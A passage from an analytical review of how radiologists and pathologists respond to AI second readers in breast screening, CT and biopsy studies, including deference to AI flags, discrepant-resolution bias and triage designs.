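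The same effect may explain some of the sensitivity that the NHS readers lost with the AI. They recalled fewer women in both groups, by 32 percentage points among those whose cancers the AI had missed and by 18 points among the healthy women it had wrongly flagged. This could reflect a general shift towards recalling fewer women. In ordinary screening, readers are already less inclined to flag women, so an AI with a similar operating point would have less room to shift them further.

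The Strasbourg experiment has the same limitation. Sossavi and colleagues reweighted their results to a population in which 0.6% had cancer, and estimated recall rates of 20.8% when the first reader was the AI and 16.8% when it was a radiologist. Both are more than three times the rate in any of the five UK services. Reweighting corrects for the proportion of cancers in the test set, but not for how readily people flag cases when they expect many cancers. The second readers also had no earlier mammograms to help them rule out harmless findings.

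Readers who expect cancer presumably accept a doubtful flag more easily than readers who see one cancer in a hundred examinations. If so, test sets overstate how often readers accept an AI's false alarms and understate how often they reject its correct flags. In Stockholm, the recall rate for flags raised only by the AI was low, at 4.6%, which is consistent with this. But the rarity of cancer could make readers more likely to rely too much on an AI when it marks nothing, because they already expect the examination to be normal.

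### How closely radiologists look at the AI's evidence

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed radiologists at a large academic hospital system over several years of routine work. They studied an AI that checks CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot blocking an artery in the lungs. The AI moves a suspicious scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows an alert with a preview of the key image and a heatmap. The full dataset covers 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists, and about 63,000 of the scans date from after the AI was introduced.

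Radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's flags and with 97% of its negative results. They accepted flags far more often than the arbitrators in Stockholm did, but their flags were also much more likely to be right, because about one in ten of these scans showed a clot, while only about one in a hundred screening mammograms shows cancer. The higher acceptance rate therefore does not mean that they trusted the AI more.

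The readers also rejected fewer of the AI's flags over time, from 30% in the first year after its introduction to 12% by the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually correct, or they may have stopped checking them as carefully. The developer also improved the interface during the study, which could have contributed. Agreement rates alone cannot separate these explanations, because the study had no independent reference standard for whether each patient had a clot.

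Repeat scans provide a little evidence. Some patients had another scan within 30 days after a radiologist rejected the AI's flag. In 65% of these cases, the radiologist and the AI agreed that the repeat scan showed no clot, and in 31% they agreed that it showed one. But the percentages suggest that this group contained only about 26 patients. Clots can also form or dissolve within a month, and doctors order repeat scans mainly for patients they are still worried about.

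The software recorded whether radiologists moved the cursor over the key image in an alert. The median radiologist did so for 32% of alerts. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also divided 153 radiologists into four groups by how often they did this before signing the report:

| Average share of alerts viewed this way | Agreement with the AI's flags |
|---|---|
| 8% | 81% |
| 18% | 88% |
| 26% | 91% |
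| 45% | 81% |

Radiologists who looked at the AI's evidence least and those who looked most both rejected about one flag in five, while those in the third group rejected one in eleven. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that those who looked least ignored the alerts and relied on their own reading, while those who looked most examined the evidence and found reasons to reject it. This is plausible, but each group had fewer than 40 radiologists, and some had read very few scans. Radiologists may also have looked more closely because they already doubted a flag.

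A low rejection rate does not mean that radiologists accepted flags without checking. For the typical radiologist, nearly all alerts arrived after the scan was open, so they could look for the clot themselves without using the preview. Even after five years, some radiologists rejected half of the AI's flags and others almost none. Unlike in the laboratory experiments, there was no clear link with experience.

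## AI as a second reader in pathology

A pathologist who disagrees with an AI about a biopsy can examine the tissue further, whereas arbitrators resolving a disagreement about a mammogram have to decide from the same images whether to recall the woman. The laboratory keeps the biopsy tissue in a block of wax and can cut deeper slices from it, or stain a slice for proteins that help tell cancer from harmless lookalikes. The pathologist can also show the slide to a colleague. These steps can often settle whether the biopsy contains cancer within days, without involving the patient again.

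Stains are much less useful for settling a cancer's grade, which describes how aggressive it looks. In prostate cancer, the pathologist judges how far the glands have lost their normal structure, scores the main patterns from 3 to 5 and adds two of those scores to give a Gleason score. Gleason scores fall into five Grade Groups. A cancer scored 3+4 belongs to Group 2 and one scored 4+3 to Group 3, so the group depends on which pattern the pathologist thinks covers more of the tumour, and no stain can settle that. If a surgeon later removes the prostate, a pathologist can grade the whole tumour, but many patients never have the operation, and the new grade is also a judgement.

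This makes it hard to tell when a grading AI is wrong. In *Retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, Ji, Zelic and colleagues (2025) plan to test one on Swedish biopsies from 1998 to 2015. They acknowledge that they cannot cleanly separate the AI's errors from inconsistency among the pathologists whose grades serve as the reference standard, so they will also compare how often the AI agrees with pathologists and how often pathologists agree with each other.

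### The Articulate Pro study

*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) describes Articulate Pro, a study of AI in routine use at three English teaching hospitals. The AI, Paige Prostate, labels each slide as suspicious or not, marks the most suspicious spot and proposes a Gleason score. All 11 participating pathologists specialised in urological pathology. The AI's maker helped design the study and write the paper but did not analyse the data.

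In one phase, the AI acted as a second reader. The pathologist worked through the case as usual, ordering any stains or second opinions, and locked the diagnosis in the study's software. The AI's results appeared only after that. The protocol required adjudication if the AI's results differed from the pathologist's on whether the patient had anything suspicious or on the highest Grade Group. A difference between Groups 4 and 5 didn't require adjudication, because it rarely affects treatment.

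To adjudicate, the pathologist could order further stains or ask a colleague, who could see both earlier opinions. Browning and colleagues chose this design because it resembles normal practice, in which a pathologist asks a colleague a specific question, but it meant that the colleague's opinion was not independent.

Two hospitals completed this phase:

| | Cases |
|---|---|
| Diagnosed by a pathologist, then checked against the AI | 386 |
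| Adjudicated because the protocol required it | 142 |
| Adjudicated because the pathologist chose to | 16 |
| Diagnosis or grade changed | 21 |
| Change might have affected treatment | 5 |

The original report therefore stood in 137 of the 158 adjudicated cases. Much of the disagreement was about grade. Before adjudication, the AI and the pathologists had put 114 of 281 cancers in different Grade Groups. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.51 at one hospital and 0.38 at the other. Browning and colleagues consider this similar to the agreement expected between pathologists. But the study's pathologists had reached 0.63 with each other in a preliminary exercise, which suggests that they agreed somewhat more with one another than with the AI.

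At each hospital, a board that included a urologist or an oncologist judged which changes might have mattered. In two of the five cases, the pathologist had first called the biopsy benign. One of these patients turned out to have a Group 1 cancer and went on to active surveillance (regular monitoring instead of immediate treatment). The other was diagnosed with atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP), a small area that looks suspicious but does not prove cancer. In the other three cases, a change of grade affected whether doctors would offer monitoring or recommend treatment. One of these patients gained the option of surveillance but chose treatment.

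The third hospital stopped this phase after 11 cases because the detailed data entry and compulsory adjudication took too much time. It moved on to the final phase, in which pathologists could consult the AI from the start and did not have to resolve disagreements. The other two hospitals had to adjudicate 37% of their cases under the protocol, about three times the highest arbitration rate among the five UK breast screening services. A department could adjudicate fewer cases by considering only disagreements that would change treatment, but the study's rules already excluded some disagreements that would not change it.

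### What happened to the disputed grades

Nineteen of the 21 changes were to the Grade Group. The paper lists the pathologist's first grade, the AI's grade and the final grade for each, so it is possible to see whose opinion prevailed:

| Final grade | Cases | Example: pathologist, AI, final |
|---|---|---|
| The same as the AI's | 9 | 3, 4, 4 |
| Between the pathologist's and the AI's | 4 | 3, 5, 4 |
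| Beyond the AI's, in the same direction | 3 | 3, 4, 5 |
| In the opposite direction from the AI's | 2 | 3, 4, 2 |
| Different, although the pathologist and the AI had agreed | 1 | 4, 4, 3 |

The final grade matched the AI's in 9 cases and matched neither the AI's nor the pathologist's in the other 10. In two of those 10, the pathologist had assigned Group 3, the AI had proposed Group 4, and adjudication settled on Group 2. If Group 2 was right, the AI was further off than the pathologist, but the disagreement still led to a correction.

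Two readers who disagree on a five-grade scale can both be wrong, whereas on a yes-or-no question, such as whether to recall a woman, one of them must be right. The AI's disagreement was a useful reason to look again, but its grade was an unreliable guide to the correct grade. A department that adopted the AI's grade whenever it disagreed with the pathologist would have differed from the adjudicators in 10 of these 19 cases, and in many other cases where the adjudicators upheld the pathologist.

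The AI's grade still gave some indication of the direction of the pathologist's mistake. It differed from the pathologist's grade in 18 of the 19 cases, and in 16 the final grade moved towards or past the AI's. However, adjudicators could see the AI's grade, so it may have influenced some of these decisions.

The study also lacks a comparison that would show how much the AI contributed. Specialists often grade the same cancer differently, so a second look at any set of cases would probably change some grades. This may explain the case in which the pathologist and the AI both chose Group 4 but the final report listed Group 3. Suppose the adjudicators had also reviewed, in the same way, a random sample of cases on which the AI agreed with the pathologist. If they had changed about 13% of those too, as they did among the 158, the AI would have been no better than chance at choosing cases to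 review.

Browning and colleagues estimate that using the AI across the UK could lead to "optimised" reports for 3,000 to 5,000 patients a year. This estimate assumes that every change was an improvement. A stain supports that assumption for the change to a Group 1 cancer. For the changes in grade, the evidence is that a colleague who knew both opinions preferred a different grade.

### How a coming AI check changed the first reading

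In the AI's clearest apparent success, a patient's diagnosis changed from benign to cancer because of a tiny area that the pathologist had already noticed. The pathologist thought the area was probably benign and had considered ordering a stain to make sure. They knew the AI would check the case next and expected it to flag the area, so they recorded a benign diagnosis and waited. The AI did flag it, and the stain then led to a diagnosis of cancer.

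Browning and colleagues say the pathologist would have ordered the stain anyway without the AI. The study therefore credits the AI with correcting a mistake that the pathologist might never have made without it. The same behaviour could also cause harm if the AI did not flag the area, because the pathologist might take that as reassurance and not order the stain.

Locking the first diagnosis stops a pathologist from copying the AI's opinion, but it doesn't show how they would work without AI. Some pathologists may have become more cautious because they knew the AI would check their diagnoses. At one hospital, pathologists diagnosed atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP) in 6.0% of cases before they had the AI, in 9.2% when it checked their locked diagnoses, and in 3.9% when they could consult it from the start. Browning and colleagues suggest that the rise to 9.2% may be random, or that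 pathologists were "over-thinking" cases so that the AI would not find something they had missed.

In the final phase, pathologists ordered fewer extra stains than before the AI was introduced. The share of cases with at least one fell from 39% to 24%, 26% to 14% and 40% to 21% at the three hospitals. The mix of diagnoses did not change significantly. Ordering fewer stains saves time and money, and many of the earlier stains may have been unnecessary. But a stain is also a check on both the pathologist and the AI, and departments lose some of that check if pathologists rely on the AI instead.

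The eight pathologists who answered the final survey ranked the AI's support for a benign diagnosis, when it flagged nothing, as its most useful function. But of the 54 cases in which the AI flagged nothing during the second-reader phase, nine had a final diagnosis of ASAP, on which pathologists themselves often disagree, and two had a final diagnosis of cancer. The pathologists had recognised both cancers before they saw the AI's result. The study did not follow patients for long enough to show whether pathologists missed any cancers after skipping a stain.

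### Biopsies of the stomach and breast

*Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies* (Aslam, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of an AI on 848 stomach biopsy cases at three NHS Wales health boards between March and June 2025. Pathologists reported each case without the AI, and the researchers then compared the AI's findings with the reports. At least two expert pathologists, who knew both opinions, discussed each disagreement and ordered stains where appropriate. At least five of the paper's 13 authors work for Ibex Medical Analytics, which makes the AI.

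The reviews found eight lesions that the original reports had missed, and the AI raised false alerts in 39 cases, or 4.6%. The published counts imply the following disagreements:

| Finding | Disagreements | Resolved in the AI's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer or high-grade abnormality | 24 | 1 |
| Low-grade abnormality | 17 | 0 |
| Intestinal metaplasia | 23 | 7 |

In intestinal metaplasia, the stomach lining comes to resemble that of the intestine. This can be a step towards cancer, so the seven patients began regular surveillance. The missed cancer was more urgent. A pathologist had signed the case off as a benign ulcer, and it was in the routine queue. After the AI gave it a high score, the clinical lead looked again, and a stain revealed cancer cells.

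The AI was right in only one of the 24 disagreements about cancer. That is close to the Danish screening example, in which one in 23 flags raised only by the AI was a cancer. However, a ratio based on a single cancer is very uncertain. Unlike the London arbitrators, the reviewers in Wales could test the tissue itself, so they could confirm a correct flag even if the tissue's appearance alone did not convince them.

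Ibex's AI for breast biopsies has worked in a similar way in live use. *Validation and real-world clinical application of an artificial intelligence algorithm* (Sandbank, Bataillon and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,954 cases at an Israeli health service. The AI alerted pathologists when its finding was more serious than their diagnosis. Three-quarters of the alerts required no change to the diagnosis, often because the AI had flagged dead tissue or benign growths. The other quarter led pathologists to order more slices or stains.

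The paper, whose authors include Ibex staff, describes four cases in which those tests changed a diagnosis but does not give the total. In two, the invasive cancer was more extensive than the pathologist had reported. In the other two, the diagnosis changed from benign to atypical ductal hyperplasia, an abnormal growth that raises the risk of later cancer. Without the total, it is unclear how often an alert was worth the extra work.

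A second look helps less when pathologists have only the image. In *Development of an artificial intelligence-based computer-aided detection system* (Taniyama, Kuraoka and colleagues, 2026), five pathologists classified 199 stomach samples, first alone and then immediately again with an AI's marks. Sensitivity rose from 92.0% to 93.0% and specificity fell from 94.7% to 94.3%, but neither change was statistically significant. Across all five pathologists, that was a net gain of about five correct cancer readings out of 500, and two more false alarms.

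The pathologists had missed cancer in about 40 readings before they saw the AI's marks. At its most sensitive setting, the AI detected 98% of the definite cancers, so it must have marked the cancer in at least half of those 40. Yet the pathologists corrected only a few. In some cases they had misinterpreted the tissue, such as by classifying a well-differentiated cancer as a benign adenoma, and pointing to the spot again would not correct that.

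### Errors that AI and pathologists share

In Wales, the AI's reported sensitivity for cancer was 100% (40 out of 40). But the researchers re-examined only the cases on which the AI and the pathologist disagreed. Where the two agreed, the original diagnosis became the reference standard, so any cancer that both had missed would be among the 785 patients counted as correctly cleared. The result shows only that the AI flagged all 39 cancers that pathologists had reported, plus one that they had not.

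This method is called discrepant resolution. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, advised against using it to calculate accuracy in its 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*. The guidance gives an invented example in which 220 people take both a new test and an established one:

| Test results | People | Have the condition | Do not have it |
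|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Only the new test positive | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Only the established test positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Both negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

A researcher who checks only the nine disagreements finds that the new test was right in eight. Assuming that the other 211 results are correct, the researcher counts 46 people with the condition, of whom the new test found 45, for a sensitivity of 98%. In fact, 51 people have the condition and the new test found 44 of them, or 86%. The error comes from seven people for whom both tests gave the same wrong result.

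Correcting the reference standard only where it disagrees with the new test can also never make the test look worse, because the corrections can only turn disagreements into agreements. The FDA points out that even settling the disagreements by coin toss would raise the apparent agreement.

An earlier study of Paige Prostate shows both problems in real biopsies. In *An independent assessment of an artificial intelligence system for prostate cancer detection* (2021), Perincheri, Levi and colleagues ran the AI on 1,876 biopsy cores from Yale and found 80 on which it disagreed with the original diagnosis. Two specialists reviewed the disputed images, mixed with 30 randomly chosen ones, without knowing the original diagnosis or the AI's result. This procedure was stricter than those in Articulate Pro or Wales.

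The AI missed five cancers on readable images, and both specialists missed the same two of them. One of these two was easier to see on deeper slices, and a stain had confirmed the other. If the specialists had made the original diagnoses from these images alone, they and the AI would have agreed that the two cores were free of cancer, and a review of disagreements would not have found either cancer.

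The specialists then looked again at some of the cores the AI had flagged, this time with its marks in view, and at least one of them now considered six more cores atypical. Perincheri and colleagues counted these six as correct flags. This raised the AI's PPV to 97.9%, after earlier corrections had raised it from 92.9% to 96.6%. The specialists may have seen real atypia that they had missed, or the marks may have persuaded them. Their readings also differed from the original diagnosis on 3 of the 29 readable images in the random sample, but Perincheri and colleagues did not use this to estimate how many undisputed diagnoses might be wrong.

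Even a large group can share an error. In *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* (2026), 11 pathologists read 150 prostate slides, and their consensus missed 2 of the 109 that contained cancer. The AI flagged all 109. However, the reference standard was the opinion of two specialists, so both misses are cases where the consensus of 11 disagreed with two people whose opinion was treated as correct.

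AI systems may be especially likely to share pathologists' errors because they are trained on pathologists' diagnoses. Paige Prostate was trained on slides paired with their pathology reports, and 31 pathologists labelled the training images for the AI used in Wales. If pathologists tend to overlook a certain kind of cancer, some training examples of it will be labelled benign, and the AI may learn to classify it as benign too.

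The number of cases two readers both miss can be roughly estimated from their disagreements, but the estimate assumes that their errors are unrelated. They seldom are, because the same lesions are hard for everyone, so the estimate is likely to be too low. It is the number of cases found only by the first reader, times the number found only by the second, divided by the number found by both. For metaplasia in Wales, that gives 7 times 5 divided by 86, or less than one case missed by both.

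This estimate can be far off, as the English screening data from Quinn and colleagues show. Per 10,000 women, both readers flagged 81 cancers and one reader alone flagged another 17. If the readers' misses had been unrelated, both would have missed about one more. Follow-up found 73 that neither had flagged. Even allowing for cancers that nobody could have seen at the time, the gap is so large that a low disagreement rate is a poor guide to how many cancers both readers missed.

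The more reliable approach is to also check some of the cases on which everyone agreed. The FDA says that valid estimates require this. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* proposes a way to calculate sensitivity and specificity when researchers test all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements. Pathology is well suited to this approach because the laboratory still has the tissue and can cut and stain it again without another biopsy.

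The main obstacle is the number of checks needed. If the AI and the pathologist both missed a diagnosis in one of every 200 cases they agreed on, a random sample of 100 such cases would contain no misses about 60% of the time. A laboratory would need to check about 600 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. It could find misses more efficiently by checking more of the cases the AI scored just below the threshold for flagging a case, as long as it also sampled some low-scoring cases, where the AI and the pathologist may both have been confident and wrong.

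## Other ways of dividing decisions between AI and readers

In the London study the AI replaced the second reader, and in the Stockholm and German trials it joined two radiologists as a third reader. Other studies have changed when the AI's assessment appears, who sees it, and whether two people still read every examination. These choices determine who can flag a woman's examination as suspicious, who can dismiss the flag, and how much work it creates.

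### An alert after the radiologist has decided

In PRAIM, a German study, the AI's warning appeared only after a radiologist had judged an examination normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the study, which included 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each examination independently, as is usual in Germany, and a consensus conference reviewed every case that either of them flagged.

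The radiologists could choose to read with AI software from Vara, a company that employs at least one of the paper's authors. The software tagged 57% of examinations as normal in the radiologists' worklist. It also selected the most suspicious 1.5% for a "safety net". Radiologists first read these examinations without marks from the AI. If they judged one normal, an alert outlined the suspicious area and prompted them to accept or reject it.

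For 260,739 women, at least one of the two radiologists used the software. The AI scored 3,959 of their examinations above the safety-net threshold. No alert appeared for 1,726 of these because the radiologist using the software had already flagged them. Radiologists saw alerts on the other 2,233 and accepted 1,077. The clinics then recalled 541 of these women and found 204 cancers.

About one alert in 11 therefore led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with one in 100 of the flags that only the AI raised in Stockholm. Women with an alert in PRAIM were also far more likely to be recalled (24% against 4.6%). The main reason is probably the threshold, since the AI in Stockholm flagged 5.5% of all women. Another reason is that an alert in PRAIM went to one radiologist, and the other may already have flagged the same woman. The 204 cancers are therefore an upper limit on how many would have been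 missed without the alerts. Eisemann and colleagues write that all 204 would have been missed, but that holds only where both radiologists had judged the examination normal.

The opposite disagreement arose when a radiologist flagged an examination that the AI had tagged "normal", and 8,032 such examinations went to the consensus conference. The conference recalled 1,905 of the women, of whom 20 (about one in 95) had cancer. Dismissing all these flags would have avoided 16% of the recalls in the AI group and missed 1.2% of the detected cancers. In Stockholm, the equivalent rule would have avoided 46% of recalls and missed 8% of cancers. PRAIM's AI was therefore a safer basis for dismissing radiologists' flags, though the rule would have dismissed fewer of them.

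The tag may also have made radiologists less thorough. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with the tag and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. Among examinations that the AI considered normal, the pair found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 when at least one radiologist used the software and 2.3 when neither did. At the higher rate, radiologists would have found about 36 of these cancers in the AI group instead of 20. The numbers are small and the two groups of examinations may have differed, so this is only weak evidence of automation bias. Even if the tag caused the whole difference, radiologists would have missed about 16 cancers because of it, while the alerts helped them find up to 204.

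Comparing the two groups is difficult because the radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI. Some read the examinations tagged "normal" in Vara's software and then switched to their usual viewer for the rest, for practical reasons such as the lack of a tool for enlarging all four images at once. As a result, the control group contained a larger share of the suspicious examinations.

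Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this and changed their analysis. They estimated how likely each pair of radiologists was to use the AI on an examination with a given tag, and gave most weight to examinations where the pair was about as likely to use it as not.

The adjustment changed the results considerably. Before it, the AI group had more recalls than the control group (44.5 per 1,000 women against 38.4) and slightly more detected cancers (6.4 against 6.0). After it, the AI group had slightly fewer recalls (37.4 against 38.3) and more detected cancers (6.7 against 5.7), a relative increase in detection of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The team tested the method on a sham intervention and found almost no effect, as expected, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so some bias could remain. The counts of alerts, recalls and cancers do not depend on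 the adjustment, so they are firmer evidence.

Over half of the extra cancers in the adjusted comparison were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), an early form that has not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never cause harm. Two or three years of follow-up will make it clearer whether the additional detection prevents later, more dangerous cancers. It should also show how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct.

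### A review after routine reading has finished

GEMINI, the Aberdeen study by de Vries and colleagues, withheld the AI's result for longer. As is routine, two people read each examination and a third settled any disagreement, all without seeing the result. Senior readers saw it only if the AI had flagged a woman whom these readers had decided not to recall.

Panels of two or three senior readers reviewed the 1,345 flags of this kind and recalled 55 women (4.1%). Eleven of these women had cancer, four of whom had already been through arbitration. The PPV of these recalls was 20%, close to the 21.9% for routine recalls at the same centre.

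The Aberdeen panels found cancers, while the reviewers at Derby and Burton, who recalled one woman in 1,135, found none. The panels' instructions, which were to recall women with subtle changes that might point to cancer as well as those with clearly suspicious findings, may help explain the difference. Many arbitrators would set themselves a higher threshold. This suggests that a programme can influence how people treat an AI's flags through its instructions, without changing the AI.

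The panels settled 63% of reviews within 30 seconds and another 27% within a minute. They recalled seven women in under 30 seconds, three of whom had cancer. The most common reason for dismissing a flag, in 54% of cases, was that the area had not changed since earlier mammograms, which the AI did not use. In another 30%, the marked area looked benign. An AI that compared images over time might therefore make many of these reviews unnecessary, although the London study showed that readers can also wrongly dismiss a cancer because it seems unchanged. The three-year follow-up that would reveal such mistakes in Aberdeen is not yet available.

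A stricter operating point would still have found 10 of the 11 cancers, with 896 reviews and 45 recalls, or about one cancer for every 90 reviews. The other 449 reviews led to 10 more recalls and found one more cancer. The exact trade-off is uncertain with so few cancers, but it shows why a programme should check how many cancers the extra reviews find when it flags more cases, as well as the average across all reviews.

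The reviews add 6% to the number of human readings if one person does each review, and about three times as much if three people do. Recalls rose by 11.3%. A safety net like PRAIM's adds much less work, with about 86 alerts per 10,000 women compared with 1,235 flags in Aberdeen. But it interrupts a radiologist who has just made a decision, whereas Aberdeen's reviewers looked at the case afresh.

### Letting the AI decide how many people read

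Neither design reduces the number of human readings. The Swedish trial MASAI reduced it by using the AI, Transpara, for triage. One radiologist read examinations that the AI scored from 1 to 9, and two read those with the top score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The radiologists could use the AI's marks to support their decisions.

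MASAI randomly assigned 105,915 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, radiologists using the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. They did 44.2% fewer readings, and false positives did not increase significantly.

The final results appeared in January 2026 in Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The abstract, which cancer.fr reproduces, gives 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI arm and 1.76 in the control arm. The ratio is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, which corresponds to a range from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. This shows that the AI arm was not worse by more than the trial's margin (non-inferiority), but it does not show that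 the AI reduced interval cancers. The AI arm also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or had reached at least the second size category (38 against 48), but the paper reports these differences only descriptively.

Sensitivity was significantly higher in the AI arm, at 80.5% against 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both. Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from how it was calculated, rather than from fewer missed cancers. The trial counted only screen-detected and interval cancers, so finding more cancers at screening raises sensitivity even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. If the AI arm had found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 at screening and had as many interval cancers as the control arm, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%.

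Screening in the AI arm found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Many of the other extra cancers might have appeared at the next screen or later, so finding them early could still be worthwhile. Some might never have caused symptoms. Results from the next screening round should help distinguish between these possibilities.

The summary of the final results does not include how often readers disagreed with the AI. That count would be useful, but harder to interpret than in PRAIM or GEMINI, where people recorded a decision before they saw the AI's result. When readers have the AI's score and marks from the start, their final decision does not show whether they agreed because the AI's output swayed them or because the cancer was obvious.

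Triage also has a less visible risk, which is that if a human reader misses a cancer with a low AI score, there is no second reader to find it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared version 1.7 of the AI, which MASAI used, with version 2.1. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, only one person would have read the scans for about one in eight of these cancers with the older version, and about one in 15 with the newer. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers.

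### Letting the AI decide alone when it is confident

Triage can go further, with no human reading the examinations that the AI scores as very low risk. In confidence-based referral, the AI decides the cases at one or both ends of its scale and people decide the uncertain ones in the middle.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened in PRAIM if nobody had read the examinations that the AI tagged as normal. Reading would have fallen by 56.7%. Compared with the control group, detection would still have been 16.7% higher, almost the same as the 17.6% in the main analysis, and recalls would have been 15% lower. Screening would have missed the cancers that radiologists found despite the tag, roughly one or two per 10,000 examinations tagged as normal.

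A prospective study published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026 found a different effect on recalls. Radiologists read only about a third of examinations, and the AI alone cleared the rest. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that detection rose by 15% and recalls by nearly 15%.

The PRAIM calculation assumed that radiologists would treat the remaining examinations as before. But removing more than half of the normal examinations more than doubles the share of cancers among those left, and the Swedish research on prevalence found that radiologists flag examinations more readily when cancers are common. This could account for part of the difference, although the two studies also used different thresholds and workflows.

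Detection rates also show little about what happens to the women whom the AI clears. In PRAIM, radiologists still read the examinations that the AI tagged "normal", which provided a check on the tag. If nobody reads those examinations, a missed cancer can be found only between screenings or at the next round, unless the programme has people read a random sample.

### Counting the AI only when it agrees with the reader

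A more cautious way to save work is to let the AI replace the second reader only when its result matches the first reader's. De Vries and colleagues simulated two versions of this with the GEMINI data. In "triage", the AI replaces the second reader whenever the results match, whether both flag the woman or both clear her. In "triage negatives", it does so only when both clear her. In all other cases, a second person reads the examination as usual.

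Under triage negatives, an AI flag does not directly lead to recall or arbitration. It only keeps the second human reader in place, so a false alarm requires just one ordinary reading. At the operating point the team chose for its main analysis, triage negatives cut human readings by 37% and recalls by 12.2%, and missed none of the 106 cancers that routine reading had found. Recalls fell because second readers could no longer flag women whom both the first reader and the AI had passed. The broader version, at a stricter operating point, cut readings by 44% but missed one cancer.

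Losing none of 106 cancers is encouraging, but it is statistically compatible with a true loss of up to about 3%. The simulation also assumed that first readers would be just as careful if only the AI had to agree with their decision to clear a woman. On its own, the design cannot find cancers that two people would miss, because a human still has to flag every suspected cancer.

For this reason, the study's main proposal combines triage negatives with the extra review of AI flags. The combination would find 10.4% more cancers than routine reading with almost the same number of recalls. It would reduce human readings by 31% if one person attended each review, 25% with two people and 19% with three. The reviews that found the 11 extra cancers had two or three people.

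### Simulating readers who defer to the AI

Most simulations assume that people decide as they did before AI was introduced. Australian researchers relaxed this assumption in 2024, using 149,105 screening episodes from the state of Victoria, where a third reader settles disagreements between the first two. They compared five pathways: the AI alone, a single reader with AI support, the AI as second reader, triage, and a "band-pass" design in which the AI decides the lowest- and highest-scoring cases and people read those in between.

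| | Cancers found | Unnecessary recalls | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as second reader | +33 (3.1%) | −354 (6.0%) | −48% |
| Band-pass | +25 (2.4%) | −779 (13.3%) | −81% |
| Triage, 90% to a single reader | −35 (3.3%) | +425 (7.3%) | −46% |

These figures assume that the AI does not influence the readers. The AI alone did better than the average single reader but worse than two readers with arbitration. A single reader with AI support also did worse than two readers with arbitration.

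The gain from using AI as the second reader is close to the London result of less than 3%. The triage result seems to contradict MASAI, but this is because replacing two readers with one can only lose cancers when the remaining reader gets no help from the AI. MASAI found more cancers, so the AI's scores or marks must have helped its readers, unless the AI also changed how they divided their attention.

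The Australian team then varied how often readers changed their minds when the AI disagreed with them. In one version, readers deferred to the AI whether or not it was right. In another, they deferred only when it was right, and in the third, only when it was wrong. Real readers would presumably fall somewhere among the three.

Using the AI as second reader was fairly robust to arbitrators wrongly deferring to it, because only the arbitrator sees its result. Even if arbitrators deferred only when the AI was wrong, they would have had to do so in about 30% of disagreements before sensitivity fell below that of the existing programme. Deferring only when the AI was right added little sensitivity, because arbitrators in these data already caught 97.5% of the cancers they saw, while the AI caught 75%. The London arbitrators had much more room to improve, because they dismissed most of the interval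 and next-round cancers that the AI had flagged.

Triage had the widest range of outcomes because the AI could influence every reader. Sensitivity would be 3.4 percentage points higher than in the existing programme if readers accepted half of the AI's useful corrections and none of its mistakes, but it could be 6.7 points lower if they followed only its mistakes. Showing every reader the AI's opinion therefore makes the results depend much more on how well readers judge when to trust it.

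The model uses a single rate of deference for every disagreement. In the automation bias experiments, however, less experienced readers deferred more, and in Stockholm the response to the AI's flag depended on how many radiologists had also flagged the case. The 30% figure is better read as a sign of which design leaves more room for deference than as a safety limit.

### What happens if the AI is bad

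An AI can also fail outright, for instance after a change of X-ray equipment. In *The Framework That Survives Bad Models*, Chen, Ohlssen and colleagues (2025) tested this by putting useless models into two designs for dividing work between AI and readers. Their data came from clinical trials of a drug for a type of spinal arthritis, in which readers score 24 places on each patient's spinal X-rays from 0 to 3 and add up the scores. The task is grading rather than detection, but the division of work resembles that in screening.

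In the first design, the AI was an independent reader. It replaced the second person, and its score counted towards the final result. In the second, it was a supporting reader, and its score did not count towards the result. The first reader's score stood if the AI agreed with it, and a second person read the X-rays if the AI disagreed.

With a moderately accurate AI, both designs gave an average score of about 10, similar to that of two human readers. Chen and colleagues then replaced the AI with one that guessed at random. As an independent reader, the random AI raised the average to 18.90. As a supporting reader, it left the average close to that of two human readers, because it disagreed with the human reader nearly every time and each disagreement brought in a second person. The supporting design therefore no longer saved human work.

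The original AI also performed poorly on a second trial, whose patients had much milder disease than those in its training data. The treatment group's average score at the start was 0.74 in the real trial, 1.18 with the AI as independent reader and 0.73 with the AI as supporting reader.

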